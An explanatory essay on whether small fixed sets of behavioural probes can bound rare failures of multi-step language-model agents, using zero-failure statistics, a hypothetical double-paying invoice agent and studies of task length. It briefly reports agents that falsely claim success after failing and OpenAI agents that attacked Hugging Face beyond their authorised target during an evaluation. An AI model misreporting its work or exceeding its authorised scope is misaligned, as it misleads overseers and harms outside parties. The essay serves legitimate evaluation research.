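# Whether fixed behavioural probes reveal rare failures of language model agents in multi-step tasks

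## What a fixed behavioural probe is and what it is asked to show

A behavioural probe is a prepared situation for an AI system, together with a rule for judging what the system does in it. A fixed probe set is a list of probes that people write in advance and reuse unchanged on each new version of the system. Developers use these sets to help decide whether a version is fit to release. The sets are often small, and people can only write probes for mistakes they have thought of. It is an open question how much a result with no failures shows about other mistakes, and this matters most for systems that take hundreds of actions without a person watching.

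Such systems are agents, meaning language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools (a search function, a database query, a payment service) and reading the results before choosing the next call. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, controls when the agent stops, and manages the context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment. One execution of an agent on one task is a run, and the recorded sequence of actions and observations is the run's trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model working together. Test results obtained before a change of harness are therefore results for a different agent.

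### The parts of a probe

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) represents a probe as s = (E, x, g, π\*). E is the environment, meaning the files, services and tools that the agent's actions change, and x is the instruction. Together they create the situation the probe's author has in mind, such as a customer who changes her mind halfway through. The checker g is a program that returns 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and π\* is a reference solution, which proves that the task can be done. Where code cannot decide whether a run succeeded, the checker can be replaced by a judge, a language model that scores the trajectory against written criteria.

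A scenario from *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for the language models inside voice agents, has all the parts of a fixed probe. A dairy cooperative's agent calls a farmer in Gujarati to collect her milk estimate for the evening. She will supply no milk because one cow has mastitis and a veterinary worker told her to discard the day's milk. She wants a short call and gives the reason only if the agent asks. This brief goes to the simulated farmer but not to the tested model, which gets the agent's 38,812-character operating document and 18 tools. A mock backend confirms the entry only if the model sends the right collection centre, the evening shift and the category for cattle health. The graders then check that the agent recorded a zero estimate with the reason and did not pressure the farmer.

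The rule for judging a probe can be hard to get right. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but under Anthropic's guide the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Huang and colleagues had one model build probes and another review them. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the reviewer found 565 in which a shortcut would have earned a pass without the intended work, and 323 in which the checker did not test the requested outcome. People make grading mistakes too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench until a researcher at Anthropic found, among other faults, that the grading rejected 96.12 because the answer key had more decimal places. After repairs, and in a less constrained harness, the model scored 95%.

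### What a probe is not, and why people keep the set fixed

In the same field, "probe" can also mean an activation probe, a simple classifier over a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, describe these classifiers as fast, low-compute monitors for deployed models. A behavioural probe, however, needs no access to the model's internals.

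A behavioural probe set differs from a capability benchmark in its purpose, though the two can have exactly the same parts (Huang and colleagues build their probes out of benchmark tasks). A benchmark measures how much an agent can do, and a low score is welcome because it leaves room for progress. A behavioural probe tests whether the agent does something it is already able to do, such as running the tests before declaring a job finished. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter offers a rule of thumb for separating what models can do from what they choose to do, which is to ask whether the model would score better if it knew it was being tested. Knowing this would not help it solve a physics problem, but may well change its answer to a question that checks for honesty.

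Finally, a live monitor checks real work. OpenAI, for instance, uses models to read real conversations and diagnose misbehaviour in them. Monitoring can catch problems that no test author foresaw, but only after they have reached a user.

The practice comes from regression testing, in which software engineers rerun old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied behavioural testing from software engineering to language models. It introduced CheckList, a method and tool for building test suites that different teams could reuse on different models. *Behavioral Probe*, a documentation page for Microsoft's testing library RAMPART, now uses the term for agents and recommends such probes for regression testing.

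A fixed set of probes is practical because it takes few resources to rerun and makes scores easier to compare. If the list has not changed, a lower score suggests that the agent has got worse, although it could also be due to chance. Microsoft's example allows for chance by repeating a probe five times with a pass mark of 0.8. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, and expects a regression suite to have a pass rate of nearly 100%. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short, but states that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

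In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two engineers at Google, advise developers to start from one recent mistake and build a test around it. They write that the resulting suite should give "unshakeable confidence" that a change did not make the agent "holistically worse". Passing these tests could justify that confidence only if it were also evidence about mistakes the tests do not cover.

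### Rare failures and unforeseen failures

A fringe failure is one that is rare in use, or one whose trigger the test authors did not foresee. Failures with unforeseen triggers are often rare too, but they can be common, and a rare failure can have a trigger that the test authors foresaw.

A probe can miss a failure that its author foresaw, because the failure is rare. For example, a program asks a server to make a charge, and the server makes it, but the reply is lost. The program receives only a timeout and may repeat the charge. Engineers have known about this problem for decades, and an experienced test author would include it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested for it using six simulated services and a ledger of what had happened in them. Six frontier models, told to do everything exactly once, repeated the action in 0.5% of these episodes, because they nearly always looked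 up the first attempt before making another. A probe for this failure is easy to write, but it would pass about 199 times in 200.

*T1* (2026), a work on training agents for long terminal tasks, reports the opposite case, a common failure that presumably no one had a test for. The harness was misconfigured so that the summary length it requested did not match the space available for context, and 98.3% of full-summary attempts failed as a result. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history, agents repeated work they had completed, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

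A failure can be rare for two reasons. Sometimes the trigger is common but the model almost always handles it, as with the lost reply, and repeating the probe will eventually reveal the failure. A failure can also be rare only because its trigger is rare, and then a probe that lacks the trigger will never reveal it, however often it is repeated. Li tested one such trigger, the late commit, in which a timed-out request is still on its way when the agent looks it up. The agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and both arrive. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes, and Li notes that earlier agent benchmarks had left the fault out.

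### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical example, a firm has an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. A run takes about 200 steps, in which the agent matches invoices to purchase orders, queries discrepancies, pays what is due and writes a closing report. Before deploying the agent, the firm's engineers write 20 probes by hand. In one, an invoice has the wrong total; in another, a supplier's bank details have changed overnight; in a third, the supplier has sent the same bill twice. In a fourth, a payment call times out, and the agent passes by checking the payment records before trying again. Each probe takes about a dozen steps, and the agent passes all 20.

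At step 60 of a real run, the agent pays an invoice. The money leaves the account, but the reply never arrives and the payment tool returns a timeout. The agent decides to come back to the invoice later and moves on. Around step 110 the context grows long, so the harness replaces the history with a summary that lists which invoices are paid and which are still open. Because the payment at step 60 was never confirmed, the summary lists that invoice as open and omits the attempt to pay it. At step 170 the agent reaches the invoice, sees what looks like a valid unpaid invoice, and pays it again.

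The firm is invented, but both of its problems are documented. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call the first "timeout-after-dispatch" and give the example of a payment that succeeds but is sent again on retry because the response was lost. The second problem comes from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this kind of compression, known as compaction, as routine in long runs, and notes that details that seem incidental may become necessary later. *You don't need long context* (2026) adds that compaction always loses information, and loses more when the history already contains an earlier summary.

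The agent's success on the timeout probe is not evidence about this case. In Li's trials, the models looked up the outcome in response to a visible error. By step 170, the invoice agent has no error in its context and nothing to look up. Li's tasks were also short, with about ten writes in the one Li calls long-horizon.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the service carries out each labelled request only once. It works if the retry carries the same label. When Li let every write accept a key, none of 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate, while both retries with a new key did. An agent that has forgotten the first payment will probably create a new key. Mansoor and colleagues instead compute the key from the agent, the action, its content and a time window, so the agent doesn't have to remember it, though a much later retry may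 fall into a new window and so get a different key. The agent's closing report is unlikely to expose the error either. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

The double payment is fringe in both senses. The engineers foresaw timeouts, but not that the agent would lose its record of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment times out in this way in one run in 100, and that the summary omits the attempt in a tenth of those runs. If the agent then always pays again, the firm pays an invoice twice in one run in 1,000.

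### Three meanings of "the probes generalise"

When the engineers say their 20 results generalise, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Saying that a probe reveals a failure may mean that the same failure appears in new contexts. To test this, Huang and colleagues build "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change everything else. For example, if an agent forgets to save a report after analysing a spreadsheet, a sibling might ask it to query a database and deliver a file. Of the failures they followed up, 94 had at least three siblings. The same error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings for 20 of these failures, in a smaller share for 26, and in none for 48. This suggests that about half of the errors were specific to one task, unless the explanation had identified the wrong trigger. Good behaviour can also depend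 on the details of a task. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna a valid idempotency key and a spare one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". A probe that used only one of these descriptions would have been misleading about the model's behaviour with the other.

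Or they may mean that probe scores predict failures that the probes don't test. Perhaps agents that overlook a wrong total also tend to pay twice, because both errors come from a habit of not checking. A probe about totals would then help predict double payments. To show this, the engineers would need results on both failures from many agents, and preferably a successful prediction for an agent whose results they had held back. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses similar data to group probes by which models pass and fail them, and reports that the groups are stable when one model at a time is left out. Even a strong correlation could have a cause other than a shared habit of not checking. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter found a modest correlation between six models' scores on an animal-welfare benchmark and on a set of logic puzzles. It suggests that both tests may reward guessing what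 the examiner wants, though it notes that six models is very few. If every agent the engineers try passes all 20 probes, the scores can't predict anything because they don't vary.

The third meaning, which a finance director would care about, is that the results bound the rate of rare failures, so that 20 passes justify a statement like "fewer than one run in 1,000 pays an invoice twice". This requires a known relation between the probes and the deployment distribution, the mix of tasks and circumstances that the agent meets in real use. Engineers who choose 20 situations because they are instructive have not sampled that mix. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* instead simulated deployment with a candidate model, counted the misbehaviour, and compared the estimates with what happened after release. For one of the four models, GPT-5.4, the researchers made their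 predictions without seeing the outcome. The estimates were informative, and better than those from production data selected to be adversarial. Even if the invoice engineers had drawn their 20 situations at random from real runs, 20 passes would be compatible with a failure rate far above one in 1,000.

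## What a clean result on a small probe set proves

Suppose the invoice engineers did draw their 20 situations at random from the agent's real work, and their checkers catch every failure. If the agent fails each run with probability p, and runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the agent would pass all 20 probes 82% of the time. Even at a rate of 14%, which would be intolerable in a payments department, it would pass them all about 5% of the time.

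### The bound after n clean runs

The usual way to turn this into an upper limit is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

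For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, describes the rule as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | 3/n | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 failure |
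|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 95% |

To claim fewer than one double payment in 1,000 runs, the engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean runs, or six million steps if the agent takes 200 steps per run. If one of those runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so they would need about 47,000 runs, with no further failures, to make the same claim. Strictly, they would also have to start again after every change of model or harness.

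A failure rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 failures in a million tasks, but a set of 20 randomly drawn tests has only a 0.2% chance of revealing at least one.

The 95% figure means that an agent that fails in 14% or more of runs would produce 20 clean runs less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of failing in less than 14% of runs. To get a probability about this agent, the engineers must also state what they believed before the test. If they considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, 20 clean runs would give a 95% probability that the true rate is below 13.3%, and a one in 22 chance of failure on the next run. If they already believed that the rate was either one in 10,000 or one in a million, they would learn almost nothing, because the probability of 20 clean runs is 99.8% in the first case and 99.998% in the second.

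Small samples are much better at ruling out high rates than low ones. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can infer with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Small probe sets work well for regression testing for the same reason. If an update makes the invoice agent fail in 30% of runs, 20 independent runs will include at least one failure 99.9% of the time.

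These limits apply only to failures that the checker detects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a study reports zero events, they ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. If a checker detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles, and 20 clean verdicts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

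### Why repeating a probe is not the same as adding one

The engineers might run each of their 20 probes 50 times, for 1,000 clean runs in all. If these were independent, the limit would be 0.3%. But all 50 runs of a probe share the same invoice, the same supplier and the same wording, so their results tend to agree. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in results that lies between probes rather than between runs of one probe. With k runs per probe, the variance of the average result is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

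1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the approximate number of independent runs that would carry the same information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this calculation for repeated trials of code editing. For 20 probes, 50 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 39 independent runs. Putting 39 into the zero-failure formula gives a limit of 7.4%, though the formula is only approximate here. More repeats of the same probes would hardly lower this limit, because the effective number of runs can never exceed 20/0.5, or 40.

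A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and between about 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. But the agents often failed these questions, and ρ may be quite different for a rare failure. The engineers can't estimate it from their own clean results either, because identical results have no variance.

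Repeats are useful when the trigger for a failure is always present, as in Li's lost-reply episodes. If each attempt has the same 0.5% chance of failing, ρ is zero, and about 600 repeats have a 95% chance of exposing the failure.

Suppose instead that one task in 5,000 contains a trigger, and that the agent fails half the time when it meets it. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000, and ρ is 0.5. Twenty randomly drawn tasks have a 0.4% chance of including the trigger. If one of them does, running it 50 times will almost certainly reveal the failure. Running 1,000 different tasks once each takes the same total number of runs as running 20 tasks 50 times each, but has a 9.5% chance of catching the failure.

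Mustahsan and colleagues give the same advice for measuring an average score. Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks reduces the error that comes from the choice of tasks and leaves the rest of the error unchanged. In their example, where results vary five times as much between tasks as within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

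### A web task that passed 20 times out of 20

In a small experiment described on an online forum, a developer ran a browser agent on four tasks with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times per model and task. After each run, a program compared the state of the page with a success condition hidden from the agent. Each model passed all 20 runs of the login task. Together, they failed 38 of 40 runs on a task that required keeping count of page elements, and 39 of 40 on one with controls that changed during the task. On a deletion task, Mistral Small failed silently 12 times and gpt-oss-120b twice.

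No agent reported a failure in any of the 160 runs, and the agents that failed reported success, so a checker that relied on their reports would have missed every failure. The 20 clean logins support an upper limit of 14% on each model's failure rate, but only for that login task.

A clean result on one page layout may not even support the same conclusion about another layout of that page. A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, failed the login task in 34 of 89 runs. Typically it logged in, took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked it. When the developer placed three decoy links above the "Logout" link, the model passed all 26 runs. According to the developer, the model still did not recognise that it had finished, but its unnecessary click no longer landed on anything harmful.

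The experiment is an illustration, not strong evidence about agents in general. One person wrote the tasks, ran them and checked the results, and nobody can repeat the Llama runs exactly because the provider has withdrawn the model. It is also unsurprising that some tasks are harder than others.

### Handwritten probes are aimed

The case against relying on a small clean set can be laid out as follows.

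1. Some failures that matter occur in only about one task in 10,000.
2. The probes are like random draws from the deployment distribution.
3. Twenty random draws catch such a failure with a chance of only 0.2%.
4. If a clean result is almost equally likely whether or not the agent has the failure, it is almost no evidence that the failure is absent.

So 20 passes should barely change anyone's mind about whether the agent has such a failure. The premise about rarity is hard to dispute for an agent that handles a million tasks, the 0.2% is arithmetic, and the premise about evidence is ordinary probability. The weak premise is that probes sample situations at random, because people who write probes look for trouble. For example, an engineer can make a payment call time out in a probe, when that might otherwise happen in one run in 100.

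Suppose a probe raises the chance of a failure from one in 10,000 to 10%. If 20 such probes give independent results, the chance that at least one reveals the failure is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A clean result would be good evidence that the agent isn't prone to this failure. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that the agent was prone to it should lower that estimate to about 11%.

Aiming probes at known weaknesses can greatly increase the rate at which they reveal failures. OpenAI built one set of difficult prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a harassment score of 0.822 on this set, meaning that about 18% of outputs broke the rules. On conversations that resembled ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns might break its harassment policy. The violation rate on the difficult prompts was therefore roughly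 300 times as high. The two figures come from different procedures, and OpenAI describes the one behind the lower figure as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but such errors would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

A clean result on a targeted test is more convincing if another model has failed the same test. OpenAI built one such test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. It measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Sol's failures prove that the test can elicit the behaviour. Twenty independent clean runs would be enough to show that Astra's rate on this test is lower than Sol's, but a rate of 10% would still be quite possible.

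So the argument from random sampling fails for mistakes that the engineers have designed probes to elicit. It still holds for other mistakes, and may understate the problem. A probe about a wrong total doesn't make a double payment more likely, and a probe that ends after a dozen steps never reaches the summary that causes one. Twenty runs drawn from real work would have a small chance of including that case. Targeting also helps less when the probes are spread across many failures. If each of 20 probes targets a different failure and has a 10% chance of eliciting it, the engineers have a 10% chance of catching any given failure, compared with 88% if all 20 targeted the same one. Reaching 88% for each of the 20 failures would take 400 probes.

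Reusing the set weakens the evidence further if developers adjust the agent until it passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that a tester may have to assume that developers have already calibrated a system to pass. If ten versions of an agent each have a failure rate of 10% on fresh random tests, each has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row, and the chance that at least one does so is 73%. If the developers release a version that passed and report only its result, the 95% limit no longer holds.

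### From aimed probes to a rate

Targeted probes do not measure how often a model fails in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its tests of difficult cases involving teenage users do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

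For a single known trigger, the engineers can still estimate a failure rate by multiplying how often the trigger occurs by how often the agent fails when it does. Suppose their logs show a lost payment reply in one run in 100, and the agent passes 20 independent probes of this situation. Its failure rate after a lost reply is then at most 14%, so failures of this kind affect at most 0.14% of runs. This limit is a hundred times lower than the one from 20 random runs, but it covers only this trigger. Unseen kinds of failure need a separate estimate.

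Splitting a failure into stages can reduce the number of runs needed much further. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, where a clean record means that it never succeeded. They reanalyse a published four-stage test in which the agent started each stage ten times from a prepared state and failed every time. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would put the upper limit on the success rate at 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. With ten failures at each of the four stages, the limit on the chance of passing all four in a row is 8.8% to the fourth power, about one in 17,000.

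The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the same 40 runs imply that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, that bound holds for only ten attempts.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the agent cannot complete the task without passing every stage. The chance of passing a stage in real use must also be no higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test does not check it. The assumption can fail when success at different stages has a shared cause. If the agent passes both stages of a task when some hidden condition holds and neither otherwise, and the condition holds in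 10% of campaigns, the agent completes the task 10% of the time rather than the 1% that multiplying would give.

The invoice engineers could split the double payment into three steps: a lost reply, a summary that omits the payment attempt, and a second payment. They could then test the last two steps from prepared states, but only if they already knew that a summary can omit a payment attempt.

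## How long tasks produce failures that short probes do not contain

The invoice engineers' probes take about a dozen steps each, while the agent's real runs take about 200. A long run may be a string of short ones that fails more often only because it has more steps. If so, short probes would contain every kind of failure that long runs contain, and the engineers could calculate the failure rate of a long run from the error rate per step.

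### What independent errors predict

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the run. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a 12-step probe fails 1.2% of the time and a 200-step run fails 18% of the time.

Even on this view, the 20 clean probes contain only 240 steps, slightly more than one real run. The zero-failure formula puts the 95% upper limit on ε at 1.24%, and an agent with that error rate would fail 92% of its 200-step runs. But the engineers could solve this problem by running more short probes. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate of a 200-step run to 1%, they would need about 60,000 clean steps, from either 300 long runs or 5,000 short probes.

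Toby Ord proposed a version of this view in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by the time a person needs for it, and suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. The agent's half-life is then the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A constant rate also predicts that the agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found that the 80% lengths were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% lengths, which does not fit a constant rate.

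### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

The largest of the studies here to compare success across task lengths is by Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks came in four lengths, from those that take a person under five minutes to those that take over two hours, with 33 tasks for each length and kind of work. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which gave 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, the mean success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. (The ten models' own figures for short tasks average 75.9%, but the difference is too small to matter.)

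Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. They assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, so with independent errors a model's success rate on long tasks would be its rate on short tasks to the fourth power. They give one model as an example for this length, and the table applies the same calculation to all ten.

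| Model | Short | Long, predicted | Long, observed | Very long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
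| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

The results on long tasks contradict the claim that success generally falls faster than expected if errors were independent. Eight of the ten models did better than this assumption predicts, and the other two fell short by margins that could be chance. But on medium tasks, which have about twice as many steps as short ones, six models did worse than predicted. Mistral Nemo succeeded 12.1% of the time, against a prediction of 28.6%.

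The long tasks also do not prove that errors are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half have a 90% risk. One-hour tasks then succeed 50% of the time overall, and assuming a single rate would lead to a prediction of 25% for two-hour tasks. The actual rate is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², or 41%. Success falls more slowly than predicted even though the hourly risk on each task stays constant.

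Khanal and colleagues attribute the decline to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if the average error rate stays the same, correlation alone should make long runs succeed more often than they would with independent errors. At an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, a 200-step run averages 0.2 errors. About 18% of runs contain at least one error if errors are independent, but only about 2% do if errors always come in bursts of ten. So if agents do worse on long tasks than their results on short tasks predict, their error rate must be higher in long tasks.

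One of the paper's own findings suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long ones. An agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors.

The drop in performance depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for completed subtasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, web research from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. The likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length takes 15 to 25. This fits the view that the drop depends on the number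 of steps. The small drop in document processing therefore shouldn't reassure the invoice engineers, because their agent makes hundreds of calls.

Short tasks sorted the models into broad groups, and the best four on short tasks were also the best four on very long ones. Within each group, short-task scores were a poor guide to performance on very long tasks. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were about equal on short tasks, but Llama was 20 points ahead on very long ones. GLM-4.5 Air lost 28 points between the shortest and longest tasks, while the other three leading models lost 11 to 14. A firm that chose among these four on short tasks alone could easily have picked GLM.

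### Whether the risk rises during a run

After his 2025 paper, Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this does not follow from curves like METR's, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Whenever the 80% length is less than a quarter of the 50% length, the curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

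Repeated runs of the same tasks can help to show whether an agent's risk of failure is constant or rises during a run. If the risk is constant, the agent should get through two separate runs of a one-hour task as often as it gets through one run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises, it should get through the two one-hour runs more often. Zhao applied this test to METR's records. In an earlier data release, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five frontier models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times for the tasks.

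The method assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for longer, and METR's data cannot confirm this because no task appears at two lengths. Zhao also notes that the apparent rise could come from tasks for which human completion time is only a loose measure of difficulty. The evidence against treating long tasks as short ones repeated is therefore only suggestive.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied task length directly in a controlled experiment. Mittal analysed 10,664 trajectories from nine mostly older models on four kinds of synthetic task, with the number of dependent steps fixed for each task. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a formula that assumes independent errors fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold.

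This result supports the simple view only weakly, because the formula is just the best of three and fails on at least one task. In that task, the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16. If errors were independent, it should have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links (0.87²). Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% with eight links to zero with 16, against a prediction of 45%. The samples are small (the rates are consistent with 15 attempts each), but the gap for both models is too large to attribute to chance. Someone who tested Qwen2.5-72B only on chains of up to four links would have seen no failures.

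Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Part of this fall may come from earlier errors carried forward. In one task, the model applies a series of edits to a text, and a single wrong edit makes every later answer wrong, even if the model makes the remaining edits correctly.

A short probe that starts from an empty history cannot detect a higher error rate late in a run, whatever the cause. Engineers could instead give the agent the record of 150 earlier steps and check its next dozen.

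### Errors that remain in the history

An early error may also cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In its manual analysis of agents' failures on three benchmarks, about 20% of the failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These are rough estimates, because whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

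When a tool fails midway through a task, the failed call and error message stay in the history and can affect the agent even if the tool recovers. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied this effect with probes that each freeze a single decision point. Each probe gives the model the instructions, the goal and any successful steps so far. It then measures how likely the model is to make a particular faulty call, such as one that lacks a required argument, before and after a record of that call failing is added. The faulty call is the same for every model. Across six small models, the probability of choosing it from four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54% when the record was added.

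Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked, and this alone produced 83% of the effect. The models were therefore mostly copying text already in their context rather than misunderstanding the error message. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

These models are tiny by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones. The frontier models in Li's study nearly always handled a visible timeout correctly. The 54% figure is therefore weak evidence about the agents that firms would trust with a 200-step task. The method is more useful than the figure, because testing a frozen decision point takes only one step.

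### When the context loses something

Gumaan also tried deleting the failed call from the history. The model then repeated the identical call 2.6 times as often as when the failed call was left in, because it was back in the context that had produced the call. The invoice agent's summary creates the same problem when it leaves out the payment attempt.

Mittal's experiment is some of the best evidence that lost context makes long tasks worse. Models performed the same operations with either the full history or only a record of the current state and the most recent part of the history. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 per doubling of the number of steps with the shortened history, compared with 0.44 with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters and the length of the context does not. A simpler explanation fits the result at least as well, which is that the shortened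 history lacked something the models needed. The experiment did not directly test the summaries that real harnesses write, which may lose more or less information than the shortened history did.

Letting the agent take notes does not necessarily help. Khanal and colleagues' second harness gave the models a notepad whose contents appeared in every prompt. The notepad reduced the partial-credit scores of six models on long and very long tasks and made little difference to the other four. The largest loss was 0.14, for Kimi K2.5. The researchers suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context.

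A short probe can start from a summary. If the engineers write the summary themselves, they will include the payment attempt unless they already suspect that a harness might omit it. It is better to give the harness the record of a long run that contains an unconfirmed payment and have it write the summary. If it omits the attempt a tenth of the time, as in the invented figures for the invoice agent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 29 summaries will omit it.

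### The same 25 probes inside real sessions

Even an intact history can change how a model responds to a fixed probe. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long working sessions, most of them coding, from people who used the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied a session up to a chosen step, ran a probe on the copy, then discarded the copy so that the probe could not affect later measurements. The 25 fixed probes included a question about the model's favourite programming language.

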